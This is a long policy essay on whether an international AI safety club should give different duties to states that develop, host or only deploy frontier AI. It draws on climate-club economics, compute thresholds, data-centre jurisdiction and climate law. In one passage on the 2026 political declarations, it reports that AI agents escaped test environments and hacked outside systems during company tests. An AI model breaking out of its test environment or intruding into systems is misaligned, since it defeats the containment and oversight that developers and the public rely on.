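# Should AI safety club obligations differ for states that develop, host or only deploy frontier AI?

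## What an AI safety club is, and who develops, hosts and uses frontier AI

An AI safety club is a proposed group of states that meet agreed AI safety rules and, in return, give one another benefits they deny to outsiders, such as a supply of advanced chips or access to their markets. Only researchers have proposed such clubs so far, and no government appears to have joined a binding one. Governments have signed political declarations with similar aims, but these do not oblige them to act.

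Any such club would have to decide what to ask of very different states. Developer states are the few whose companies control the training of the most capable AI models, or from which companies carry out that training. A host state has enough AI computing capacity on its territory to train or run such models, whoever owns or rents that capacity. A deployer state uses the models but neither develops them nor hosts capacity on that scale. If all members accept the same rules, most will promise to supervise work that never happens on their territory. If some get lighter rules, companies may move their development work to the states with the lightest rules. Climate diplomats have struggled with a similar choice under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, by which all states share a duty but owe different amounts.

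### How a club works

The model comes from climate economics. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, began with free-riding: a country enjoys the benefit of other countries' emission cuts whether or not it makes any itself. He put the problem into a small model in which countries differ only in size. Each one picks the carbon price that maximises its own welfare, meaning its output minus the cost of cutting emissions minus the climate damage it suffers. The price it picks is

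τ = θ × γ

where γ is the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does to the whole world and θ is the country's share of world output. Suppose a ton does $40 of damage. A country with 5 per cent of world output will then charge its own emitters $2 a ton, because the other $38 of harm lands on somebody else. With ten equal countries, the average price comes to a tenth of the efficient one. With countries of the sizes they really are, Nordhaus puts it at about 12 per cent.

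A treaty without penalties barely improves on this. If two countries form a coalition, each counts the other's damage as well as its own, and either would lose by leaving. But as more countries join, the agreed price rises further above what any of them would choose alone, and eventually a member does better by leaving while the others continue. If the countries are identical, only coalitions of two or three are stable. Ten countries would form five pairs, with an average price one-fifth of the efficient level. Nordhaus calls this the small coalition paradox.

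Nordhaus's remedy is to penalize countries that stay out. Members agree on a target carbon price, say $25 a ton, and each reaches it through a tax, tradable permits or both. They also put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulation, a fairly low tariff draws in most countries as long as the target price is no higher than $50 a ton. He assumes that governments pursue national economic welfare and are not swayed by ideology or short-sightedness. He describes the club as a blueprint that will never exist in its pure form.

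The parts carry over to AI roughly as follows.

| Part | Climate club | AI safety club |
|---|---|---|
| Shared good | Less warming | Fewer catastrophic accidents and misuses of AI |
| Benefit members can withhold | Trade with members free of the club's tariff | AI chips, use of frontier models, market access |
| Condition of entry | A minimum domestic carbon price | Agreed safety rules |
| Penalty for staying out | A tariff on all exports to members | Loss of the chips, models or market access |

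A climate club's tariff makes an outsider poorer but leaves it free to emit. Withholding chips makes it harder for an outsider to train a dangerous AI model, so the penalty itself removes some of the risk. This matters a good deal for whether some states should get lighter terms, because the penalty reduces risk only where somebody might train such a model. Cutting off a state that just wants to use AI in its hospitals and tax offices harms that state without making AI safer.

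Nordhaus lists four conditions for a successful club: a good that members can share, terms that leave each member better off, a way to exclude or penalise outsiders without much harm to members, and a membership that nobody wants to leave. Exclusion looks feasible for AI, at least for the state whose companies hold the models. In June 2026 the European AI Forum, an industry group, published *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) to protest against a US directive that it said blocked foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US company Anthropic's most advanced models. If that account is right, one government could cut off users worldwide by giving an order to one company.

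Excluding states would lose the company customers, though, and give those states a reason to build their own models. Uppsala University (2026) describes how mid-sized economies must choose between adopting foreign systems, which makes them dependent on whoever controls those systems, and holding back, which risks leaving them permanently behind. It proposes that these states instead pool computing power, energy, talent and data to develop frontier models together. The more realistic that option becomes, the less effective a threat of exclusion will be, and the more the club will have to offer.

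The case for lighter terms starts from the requirement that each member benefit on balance from joining. A small deployer state that has to pay for a staff of model evaluators with nothing to evaluate gets little in return. But lighter rules for some states are only one way to reduce that burden. In Nordhaus's club, every member accepts the same carbon price, and a country that emits little has little to cut. An AI club could likewise write one rule for all members that requires action only where someone trains a large model.

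### Frontier models, compute, chips and data centres

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Capability is hard to write into a rule because nobody knows it for certain until the model has been built and tested. Rule-makers therefore usually use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, has recommended treating any model trained on 10^25 FLOP or more as high-risk.

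A good AI chip of a few years ago could sustain roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need about 290,000 days to reach 10^25 operations, and ten thousand chips would need about a month. Compute thresholds appeal to regulators because the total can be estimated in advance from the number of chips and the length of the job. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and a developer with better methods can get more capability from the same amount of it.

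AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of these operations in parallel. They are small, valuable and easy to ship, so a state that restricts their export has to worry about chip diversion, which is the movement of controlled chips to a buyer, place or use that the export conditions forbid.

A data centre is a building that supplies such chips with power, cooling and fast connections. The same building can train a new model or run a finished one for customers. Its owner and tenant can be from two different countries, and the building can be in a third. A developer carries out an offshore training run when it trains a model in a data centre in another state, which it can do without moving any staff.

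A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already write them. A developer who wants to operate a system has to show that it is safe, and it is not enough that an inspector finds no fault.

### The full set of duties

Lighter duties need a baseline. A useful one comes from a group of scientists in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). IDAIS stands for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and its statement is a proposal that binds nobody. Rewritten as promises that a developer state might make to a club, its main demands come to four:

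- The state requires a safety case from any developer that wants to deploy a model above an agreed level of capability.
- It requires independent evaluation before deployment, by outsiders with enough access to the developer's staff, systems and records to check what the developer claims.
- It registers models, collects reports of serious incidents, shares them with other states' authorities and keeps plans for an emergency.
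- It gives some authority the legal power to stop a training run or a deployment. IDAIS suggests that, past an early-warning threshold, independent experts could have to approve the safety case before training goes any further. It also wants tripwires, meaning signs agreed in advance that set off a response.

IDAIS adds monitoring after release, including reports on where people have built AI into critical systems. Much of that information comes from the countries where the model is used, which may not include the developer's home state.

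Duties under this baseline already vary with a model's capabilities, before any distinction between kinds of state, because models below the early-warning thresholds would need only limited testing. Part of the baseline is not yet achievable. IDAIS wants a safety case to be a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, but it concedes in the same statement that the science needed to control advanced AI does not yet exist. A developer state could therefore promise today to require safety cases, but not that they would meet this standard.

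IDAIS also suggests that states could enforce the rules on one another as a club would, through incentives and penalties such as making market access depend on compliance.

### Where frontier AI is made, housed and used

How many states would the full duties touch? The usual counts measure three different things, and it is easy to mix them up.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from US institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and three from European institutions. Stanford assigns a model to the country of the organisation that made it, so a model that a US company trained in a Gulf data centre would count as American. "Notable" is a wider category than "frontier", so probably fewer states develop frontier models than these totals suggest.

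*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, 2025) groups AI supercomputers by where they are located, regardless of who owns them. As of March 2025, about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its dataset was in the United States and about 15 per cent was in China. These shares are rough because the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and it will understate the capacity of a state that publishes little about its data centres.

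AI use is distributed differently across countries from development and hosting. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that 64 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61 per cent in Singapore used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28 per cent in the United States. Microsoft counts people where they live and includes everyday use of ordinary chatbots, so these percentages show how widely people use AI but reveal very little about how much they depend on the most capable models.

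All these figures describe 2024 or 2025, and companies have built a great deal of capacity since, so the order of the countries is more reliable than their exact shares. Development and hosting were heavily concentrated in two countries, while use was widespread and was highest per head in some countries that trained few of the leading models. A club that wrote rules only for developer states would cover very few states. If either of the two largest stayed outside, the club would miss much of the activity it was set up to govern.

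### The two political texts of autumn 2026

Both stayed outside the declarations that governments signed that autumn. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". It followed alarming disclosures by AI companies that summer. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that OpenAI had disclosed in July that its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, and that Anthropic and Meta had reported break-ins by their own models during tests.

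*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks the members of the United Nations to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

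Press reports differ on how many countries signed. The original list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gave 21 countries plus the Commission, perhaps by counting the Commission twice. She also noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. Nine more countries joined soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*, which would bring the total to 29 countries. At the end of October the United States and China had still not joined.

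The signatories had by then begun discussing next steps. After a virtual meeting of leaders, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested on 28 October that interested countries start with a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents and near misses, like those airlines use. He wanted governments, businesses and other users of frontier models to share what they learn. This would give deployer states something to contribute.

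The second text came out of a meeting that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also named Japan. The official list includes a Japanese company, Sakana AI, but not the Japanese government, although it remained open to new names. Five of the six governments had already signed the Call for Control at its launch, so the Paris text added few states, but it also added ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. The US government, Google and Meta did not sign, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* pointed out. The US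 companies that signed therefore did so without any promise from the government that could compel them to comply.

The signatories commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also promise early warnings of serious incidents. BetaKit reports that the companies agreed to some independent testing and to shutting down systems that go wrong. These commitments resemble parts of the baseline above, but nobody enforces them. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA also complained that the call lacks a means of enforcement.

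The declaration's second commitment bears on whether states should have unequal duties. In the text that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the signatories say that everyone involved in AI should answer for what they do, "based on their role in this ecosystem". They earlier name states, companies and international organisations as actors, so the phrase can be read as support for asking more of a state that develops AI than of one that deploys it, though this reading relies on only a few words. Macron's summary, in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*, was narrower. He spoke of holding those who develop models accountable, which most naturally means companies.

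The Call for Control distinguishes companies from governments but does not distinguish between types of government. Kenya, Germany and the United Arab Emirates signed the same three requests. Neither text sets binding duties by type of state or provides a test for deciding which type a state is.

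## How to tell a developer state from a host or a deployer

An inspector could sort states with two measurements. A state is a developer if someone on its territory directs a training run above an agreed compute threshold, or if one of its companies controls such a run abroad. It is a host if the AI computing capacity on its territory exceeds an agreed amount. A state below both thresholds is a deployer. Some states, including the United States, are above both, so the inspector has to take both measurements for every state.

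### Where to draw the lines

Existing laws set several thresholds for training compute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 10^23 FLOP for the European Union's basic duties and 10^25 for its heaviest. California and New York use 10^26 and cover only developers that had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year.

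The number of developer states depends on which training compute threshold the club chooses. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The US companies xAI and OpenAI made the top three. If a club used 10^26 and relied on that list, the United States would be the only developer state, and China would not count as one.

The list of three is probably incomplete. It omits Anthropic's Mythos, whose release in April alarmed the White House, either because Mythos took less compute or because outsiders do not know how much it took. An inspector would therefore need the developers' own records. The club would also need a way to handle a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. In the EU, the European AI Office can designate such a model directly.

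The line for hosts can follow from the line for developers. Let C be the training threshold, r the number of operations that one chip sustains each second, and t the longest time a developer would plausibly spend on one run. A state can house a frontier training run once it has

N = C / (r × t)

chips. Take a threshold of 10^26, the older type of chip at 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and a run of 90 days. N comes to about 32,000 chips. With a threshold of 10^25 it is about 3,200. Newer chips do more work each, so the club should add up operations per second and not chips.

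These states are hard to count. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins tried to do so from public information. In October 2023 they checked which AI chips six large US and Chinese cloud companies offered in each of their cloud regions, which are clusters of connected data centres near a named city. They classed countries with chips suited to training as "Compute North", those with chips better suited to running finished models as "Compute South", and those with no AI chips in the public cloud as "Compute Desert".

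Anyone can repeat this method, but it records the type of chip in each region, not the number. Cloud companies keep the numbers secret, and none of the ten experts the researchers interviewed could or would supply them. The method also leaves out private clusters, such as those Meta used to train its Llama models. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a later count, in which 33 countries had AI chips in the public cloud and 24 of those had infrastructure for training. A club that used this test would classify those 24 as host states, though some may have very few chips. The club would do better to make data centre operators declare what they have installed, and then check the declarations against electricity use and delivery records.

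### Which state a data centre belongs to

Suppose a US developer trains a model in a Malaysian data centre. A company headquartered in Singapore runs the building, and a Japanese leasing company owns the chips. The developer keeps the weights, the finished model's numerical parameters, on its own servers in the United States. Four reasonable tests would then each identify a different state.

| Test | State responsible | What an inspector would examine |
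|---|---|---|
| Territory | Malaysia | The building, its power supply and its chips |
| Nationality of the operator | Singapore | Records of customers and large jobs |
| Ownership of the chips | Japan | Sale and lease contracts |
| Control of the weights | United States | Test results, access to the model and decisions to release it |

The choice between territory and nationality affects a large part of the world's capacity. International law recognises both as grounds for jurisdiction. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected 775 data centre projects outside the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024, and found that US companies operated 48 per cent of them by investment value. An industry estimate put 54 per cent of the world's capacity on US territory. If the United States can also make claims on the US-run part of the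 remaining 46 per cent, its share comes to

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

or about three-quarters. This is a rough figure. Richardson and colleagues used money as a stand-in for compute, included projects that nobody had built yet, and could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the value. They also had little data on Chinese projects, which could make the figure too high. But they could confirm a domestic operator for only 11 per cent of the value, which suggests that many states would be hosts under a territorial test and would drop out under a test of nationality.

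Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, add another possibility, the nationality of the company that sells the chips. This may help show who depends on whom, but it is a poor way to sort club members. Richardson and colleagues found that every AI project whose chip type they could identify used US-designed chips, so this test would assign nearly every data centre to the United States. Sorting by who owns the chips is not much better, because a leasing company may know nothing about what its customers compute.

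Control of the weights matters most for duties that concern the model itself, because whoever holds the weights can test, change or withdraw the model. The US directive to Anthropic in June 2026 relied on that control. But classifying states by who controls the weights doesn't work for an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. It can also make a state look more independent than it is. US companies now sell governments "sovereign" AI services, and Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these increase domestic control over infrastructure and data but often rearrange a state's dependence on foreign suppliers. A ministry that runs a US model in its own building may still be unable to inspect or alter it.

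Using one of these tests for everything seems a mistake, so the club should decide for each duty which state can carry it out. Malaysia can send inspectors into a data centre on its territory, but it cannot make a US developer write a safety case as easily as the US government can. As Richardson and colleagues point out, a legal claim is also different from control, since several governments may claim jurisdiction over the same data centre but only some of them can make the operator obey. The state where the data centre is located should handle physical inspection. It should also handle customer records, perhaps together with the operator's home state. Tests before release should fall to the state that can give orders to whoever holds the weights.

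### The roles of firms and the roles of states

AI laws already assign duties by role, but to firms rather than states. The laws of California and New York bind only developers, according to CSIS. Illinois has added independent evaluators. California's earlier bill, S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have bound companies that rent out computing clusters. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) explains why these companies might deserve a separate role. Most AI developers cannot afford to build their own data centres, so they rent computing power, and governments can intervene through the companies that provide it.

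Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, apply the distinction between developers and deployers to whole countries. They think there are perhaps two to four genuine developer states and many deployer states. They also see a grey zone between the two groups, made up of countries with important intermediaries or with firms that modify models so heavily that they might count as developers.

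This is less useful for allocating duties than for describing power in the industry, because a firm's role depends on what it does with a particular model. The same bank can build one model, fine-tune another and buy access to a third. A country contains thousands of firms and can have developers, compute providers and deployers at the same time. Its duties also differ from a firm's. The firm tests the model, while the state passes the law that requires the test, pays for a regulator and punishes firms that skip the test. A state therefore needs powers over each kind of firm it contains, and a single label for the state will usually be wrong about some of them.

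### Five hard cases

**The United Arab Emirates** has firms or agencies in every role. In May 2025, the UAE and US governments unveiled a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the start of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirati company G42 leads the project with US partners. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a September Reuters report in The Straits Times, said the first 200 megawatts were due to come online before the end of the year.

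If each chip draws between one and two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, 200 megawatts can power 100,000 to 200,000 chips. That is at least three times the 32,000 in the example above, and together the chips could pass 10^26 operations in between two weeks and a month. So the UAE becomes a host state as soon as this first part is running. In October 2023, the census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues found three cloud regions there, none with AI chips, which made the UAE a Compute Desert.

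Whether the UAE is also a developer state depends on the threshold. In *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, Cabral (2026) names two Emirati models, Jais and K2 Think, and quotes the minister on exporting such models to countries that cannot build their own. Neither is among Epoch's three models above 10^26. If the threshold were lower, an inspector would have to ask for the training records. A minority stake in a foreign developer should not make the UAE a developer state, because it does not let a government inspect or stop a training run. In *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, Lee (2026) writes that funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

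The Emirati campus also shows why a club should add up all the capacity in a state. The Straits Times reported that, after Iranian missile and drone attacks, the authorities would probably spread the later phases over several sites. They want to protect the data centres and have no need to evade any rule, but if a club counted each building separately, this could bring every one of them below the threshold.

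**Malaysia** is the simplest case to classify under a territorial test, but it is confusing under any other. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that Amazon and Microsoft have opened or announced cloud regions there, so foreign companies run a good part of the capacity, and their customers may be foreign too. These data centres can do more than serve nearby users. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) explains that a developer can train a model far from its users, because training does not involve the constant exchange of data with them that running an application does.

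Malaysia should not count as a developer state if a foreign tenant carries out a frontier training run there but directs it from its offices abroad. The engineers and the weights may never be in Malaysia, and no Malaysian authority could judge a safety case without the tenant's help. Malaysia would owe the duties of a host, which include knowing that the run is taking place, and the tenant's home state would owe those of a developer.

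**France** has a developer, Mistral AI, but it is not among the leaders. Hacker and colleagues place France with the UK and the UAE as states that have a limited number of powerful models. None of Epoch's three largest models is French, so France is not a developer state at a threshold of 10^26, but it could become one if the club lowered the threshold to 10^25. Under California's revenue condition, France's status would also depend on Mistral's revenue, which has little to do with how dangerous a model is. If the threshold stays fixed, a company that remains two years behind the leaders will still cross it as computing gets cheaper. That may suit a club that worries about what a model can do, but a club that only wants to supervise the most advanced work will have to keep raising the threshold. France also belongs to the EU, which itself regulates AI developers, so the club might have to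 negotiate some duties with Brussels and others with Paris.

Singapore is a problem for the nationality test. A company can have its legal seat there, its engineers in another country and its chips in a third. Richardson and colleagues assigned companies to countries by headquarters. A club could instead use the place of registration or the nationality of the ultimate owner, but a company that wanted lighter rules would choose its seat accordingly. The place from which people direct the training is harder to fake. Singapore is also a trading hub, which neither measurement captures. A dealer there can buy and resell chips that are never installed in Singapore. Singapore had five cloud regions with AI chips in 2023, so it may be a host anyway, but its duties over trade should not depend on that.

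The last case is **a state whose firms only fine-tune open-weight models**, which means training a finished model a little further on specialised data. There could be many such states, since CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes countries racing to train or fine-tune their own language models. Hacker and colleagues found two ways to read the EU's AI Act on fine-tuning. On the first, any fine-tuning makes a firm a provider, the Act's word for a developer, although its duties should be limited to the change it made. On the second, which they prefer, the firm becomes a provider only if it significantly alters the model's risks, for instance by removing safety features. Every firm that fine-tunes would still have to check whether it had significantly altered those risks.

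S.B. 1047 would instead have counted a fine-tuner as a developer only if it used at least 10^25 operations and spent $10 million on the fine-tuning. Firms could tell whether the rule covered them, but somebody can strip the safeguards from a model for much less than $10 million. A state with many ordinary fine-tuners is still a deployer and should have a deployer's duties. If one small firm there starts to sell a model without safeguards, the state should not have to set up everything that a developer state needs, but it does need the power to stop that firm.

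### Whether chip-making states need a fourth role

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea can delay a frontier training run without hosting it. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe a supply chain in which the US company Nvidia leads the design of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC dominates their manufacture, and the Dutch company ASML is the only producer of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix supply memory. Neither of the two measurements covers this supply chain, so a club that used them alone might call Taiwan a deployer and give it the same duties as a country that imports all its chips, even though Taiwanese factories make the chips that are the club's main benefit.

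These states may also be hosts. In the 2023 census the Netherlands was the only country outside the United States with a cloud region that offered Nvidia's H100, then the most powerful chip for training. Richardson and colleagues name Taiwan and South Korea among the places with large data centre investments and no identifiable US or Chinese operator. But a host's duties concern what happens inside data centres, not the making or exporting of chips.

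If the club works from lists of states, it needs a fourth list, for suppliers, which would be awkward to draw up. In February 2026 G42 unveiled a very large chip that it had developed with the US company Cerebras on a wafer made by TSMC, according to *UAE unveils world's largest AI chip with 4 trillion transistors* (Saseendran, 2026). The UAE could argue either that this makes it a supplier or that it doesn't. An export rule would avoid that dispute. It could require any member to license and report shipments of specified chips, memory and chip-making machines, which would bind the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States without classifying them as suppliers.

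### Duties that follow a list and duties that follow an activity

Hard cases arise because a label covers a whole state, while the risk comes from particular activities within it. A club can respond with either status-based or activity-based duties. Under status-based duties, an annex lists each member as a developer, host or deployer, and that listing determines its obligations. Under activity-based duties, every member accepts the same text, but each obligation applies to a member only if someone there carries out the activity it describes.

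Lawyers have long discussed a similar choice, mostly in connection with developing countries. Magraw (1990), in *Legal Treatment of Developing Countries*, divides norms into differential, contextual and absolute ones. As lawyers generally use these terms, a differential norm explicitly sets different standards for different groups of states. A contextual norm has the same wording for every state, but what it requires can depend on a state's circumstances. An absolute norm requires the same of every state, whatever its circumstances.

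A status-based duty is differential, while an activity-based duty can be absolute or contextual, depending on its wording. "A member shall inspect every data centre on its territory above this capacity" is absolute, even though it requires nothing of a member without such a data centre. "A member shall supervise its data centres in keeping with its resources" is contextual. A state with a huge new data centre and a tiny regulator could use this second wording to excuse almost any lapse in supervision, even though it sounds fairer. A club might reasonably give that state money or lend it inspectors, but should not accept less inspection.

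Both approaches have precedents. Blum (2011) observes in *On a Differential Law of War* that trade and environmental law often vary duties according to what states are capable of, or at least aspire to. The law of war, however, applies the same rules to all belligerents. For example, a state without an air force accepts the same rules on bombing as other states, but has little to do under them until it buys aircraft.

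### A data centre that opens two years after a state joins

Suppose a state joins the club as a deployer in January 2027 and opens a data centre with 50,000 of the older chips in January 2029. Running at full capacity, these chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days.

Under status-based rules, the annex still lists the state as a deployer on the day the data centre opens, and the state has no host obligations until the members amend the annex. If they meet once a year and an amendment takes six months to enter into force, that could take 18 months, long enough for nine such training runs in a row. The new host has good reason to delay the vote, and so does any member whose companies rent the chips.

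The club could speed this up by letting its secretariat change the list. In the EU, the European AI Office has a similar power over models and can move one into the strictest category by itself. CSIS contrasts this with an abandoned California proposal, under which the attorney general would have needed to return to the legislature before adding smaller developers, a slower but more democratic process. Governments would probably insist on something closer to the California proposal, because the secretariat would be adding duties to a sovereign state rather than a company.

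Under activity-based rules, the host's duties begin when the installed capacity passes the threshold, without anyone having to reclassify the state. This closes the legal gap, but the state may still have no inspectors and no law that lets them into the building, and the other members may not know that the data centre exists. So at least the duty to find out about large projects and report them before they open has to apply to every member from the start, including those with no data centres.

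Notice at the time of the building permit would give most states a year or more to pass a law and hire people. According to Saseendran, G42's chief executive said his company chose its site in June 2025, when it was empty desert. He called the project one of the fastest of its kind in the world, but its first 200 megawatts were still not online in September 2026. A project of this size is also hard to hide. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current electricity demand.

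The operator should notify its host government before ordering the chips, and the government should then tell the secretariat. Members that export chips should report large shipments separately, so that a host that stays silent can expect someone to notice. These reports would miss a data centre that switches from serving users to training, because the building and the chips stay the same. To cover that case, the developer and the operator would each have to report a large training run to their own government before it starts.

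The secretariat would compare these reports and publish which duties are in force in each state. A duty should take effect even if the secretariat fails to publish it. If a state disputes the measurement, it should carry out the host's duties while the experts check, since a few months of unnecessary inspections would do much less harm than a few months without necessary ones. If the state later closes the data centre, the duties should end once someone has confirmed where the chips went.

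## Common but differentiated responsibilities, and whether its reasons hold for AI

Suppose two club members, one rich and one poor, open data centres of the same size. Under an activity-based rule, both must accept the same inspections. The poorer state may object that it did little to create the danger, has less money to deal with it and needs the business more. Developing countries have made much the same argument about climate change for over thirty years. The climate treaties include a good part of it as the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR).

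The argument from past harm mostly fails for frontier AI. The arguments from capability and development are stronger, but they support help and access more than they support lighter safety rules.

### The principle in its own words

Governments adopted the principle in June 1992 as Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration, a non-binding statement from a UN conference on the environment. They gave "the different contributions to global environmental degradation" as the reason states' responsibilities should differ. Developed countries also acknowledged a responsibility of their own, because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and because of the technology and money they command. Principle 7 therefore relies on both contribution and capability.

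The UN climate convention, a binding treaty from the same year, has a more cautious version that omits the reference to different contributions. Under Article 3(1), states should protect the climate on the basis of equity and according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should take the lead. Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, explains that diplomats took more care over the working clauses of a treaty than over a declaration. The United States proposed numerous amendments to keep the principle from binding anyone or spreading into general international law.

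Article 4(1) is a better guide to what the principle means in practice. It mentions CBDR and each state's "specific national and regional development priorities, objectives and circumstances", but still sets duties for every party. All parties must publish an inventory of their emissions, draw up a national programme of climate measures and report on what they have done. Article 4(2) adds a duty for the countries in Annex I, a list of developed and former communist states, which must adopt policies that limit their emissions. A poor country can therefore emit more, but it must still count and report its emissions.

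In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments repeated the principle and added "in the light of different national circumstances". According to Rajamani, the new words were useful because they were ambiguous. China and India could argue that they changed nothing, since a country's capabilities had always been able to grow, while the United States could argue that the old categories were no longer fixed. The negotiators also left out the annexes and never defined "developed" or "developing", so states have some room to classify themselves.

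Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* (2026) contrasts the agreement's requirement that every country's climate plan improve on the previous one with its allowance for unequal past contributions and resources. An AI club would face a similar choice between asking what each state can do next and asking who caused the problem.

### The court's opinion of July 2025

On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave a unanimous advisory opinion on states' obligations under climate law. The UN General Assembly had requested the opinion after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a small Pacific island state. Advisory opinions are not binding, but courts and negotiators take them seriously.

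The court found that states should share the burdens of climate action equitably, based on their historical and current contributions to emissions, their current capabilities and their national circumstances. Rajamani regards the mention of historical contributions as a real advance for developing countries, because the treaties had never clearly made past emissions a reason for unequal duties. According to her, the only reference to "historical responsibility" in the decisions under those treaties comes from a 2010 text that the Mexican chair of the talks drafted and gave exhausted delegates to accept or reject as it stood.

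The court also found that a state's status as developed or developing depends on its current circumstances. The Cambridge International Law Journal's *Dynamic differentiation and common but differentiated responsibilities under the Paris Agreement* points out that a country can move in either direction. The court described a spectrum from the most developed states to the least developed. The states in between include some that have grown much richer since 1992, and some of these now emit a great deal and can afford to act. A University of Auckland commentary interprets this as the end of the division of the world into two camps.

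One of the judges, Xue Hanqin, objected that the court gave no credible criteria for identifying the states in the middle of the spectrum. By her count, there would be 110 of these developing states, between 40 developed and 44 least developed ones. Rajamani agrees that the criteria are missing but replies that the treaties had none for the other groups either. Countries had largely put themselves on the 1992 list, which at the time roughly matched the membership of the OECD, a group of rich economies.

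The court's remarks on due diligence matter most for AI. Under customary law, which binds states without a treaty, a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities under its jurisdiction from doing significant harm to the environment. This is an obligation of conduct, so a state that makes every effort and still fails has not broken it. The effort required depends partly on a state's capability, which the court called a key factor, and developed states must take more demanding measures than others. The required effort also rises with the risk of harm, the urgency and the state of scientific knowledge.

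None of this obliges an AI club to treat its members unequally. The court treated CBDR as a guide to interpreting environmental law and found that it creates no new obligations by itself. An AI club would have to adopt the principle on its merits, and those depend on three premises:

1. States that contributed more to the harm owe more.
2. States with more capability owe more.
3. Poorer states are entitled to room to develop.

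### Who contributed to the harm

Past emissions matter because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere. A ton that a British factory emitted in 1900 still adds to warming today. According to figures the court cited from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, developed countries emitted 57 per cent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries emitted 0.4 per cent. About 58 per cent of all emissions since industrialisation began came before 1990, so a rule that ignored past emissions would leave out most of the cause.

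The risk from AI lies mainly in what somebody is about to train or release. A model trained in 2023 that did no harm does not make a 2027 training run more dangerous in the way that old emissions make new ones more dangerous.

A club could try counting past compute anyway. Suppose that the total compute used in frontier training grows by a factor g each year. The latest year's share of all the compute ever used would then be

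1 − 1/g

If the total quadruples every year, the latest year accounts for three-quarters of it. Now suppose that a newcomer matches the established leader for one year. The leader's total, counting all its earlier years, is 4/3 of what it used in the latest year, so the newcomer already has

1 / (1 + 4/3) ≈ 0.43

or 43 per cent of the combined total. No country could catch up with a century of British or American emissions in a year. Fourfold growth is only an assumption, but with any fast growth a historical measure soon turns into a measure of who is training large models now.

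Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. If people later find a way to make the model dangerous, its release will have added to a lasting stock of risk, much as old emissions did. Stolen weights pose a similar problem. These past contributions to risk are a reason to ask more of the states whose companies released or lost the models, such as paying for defences in other countries, but they don't support lighter duties for a state that wants to start training now.

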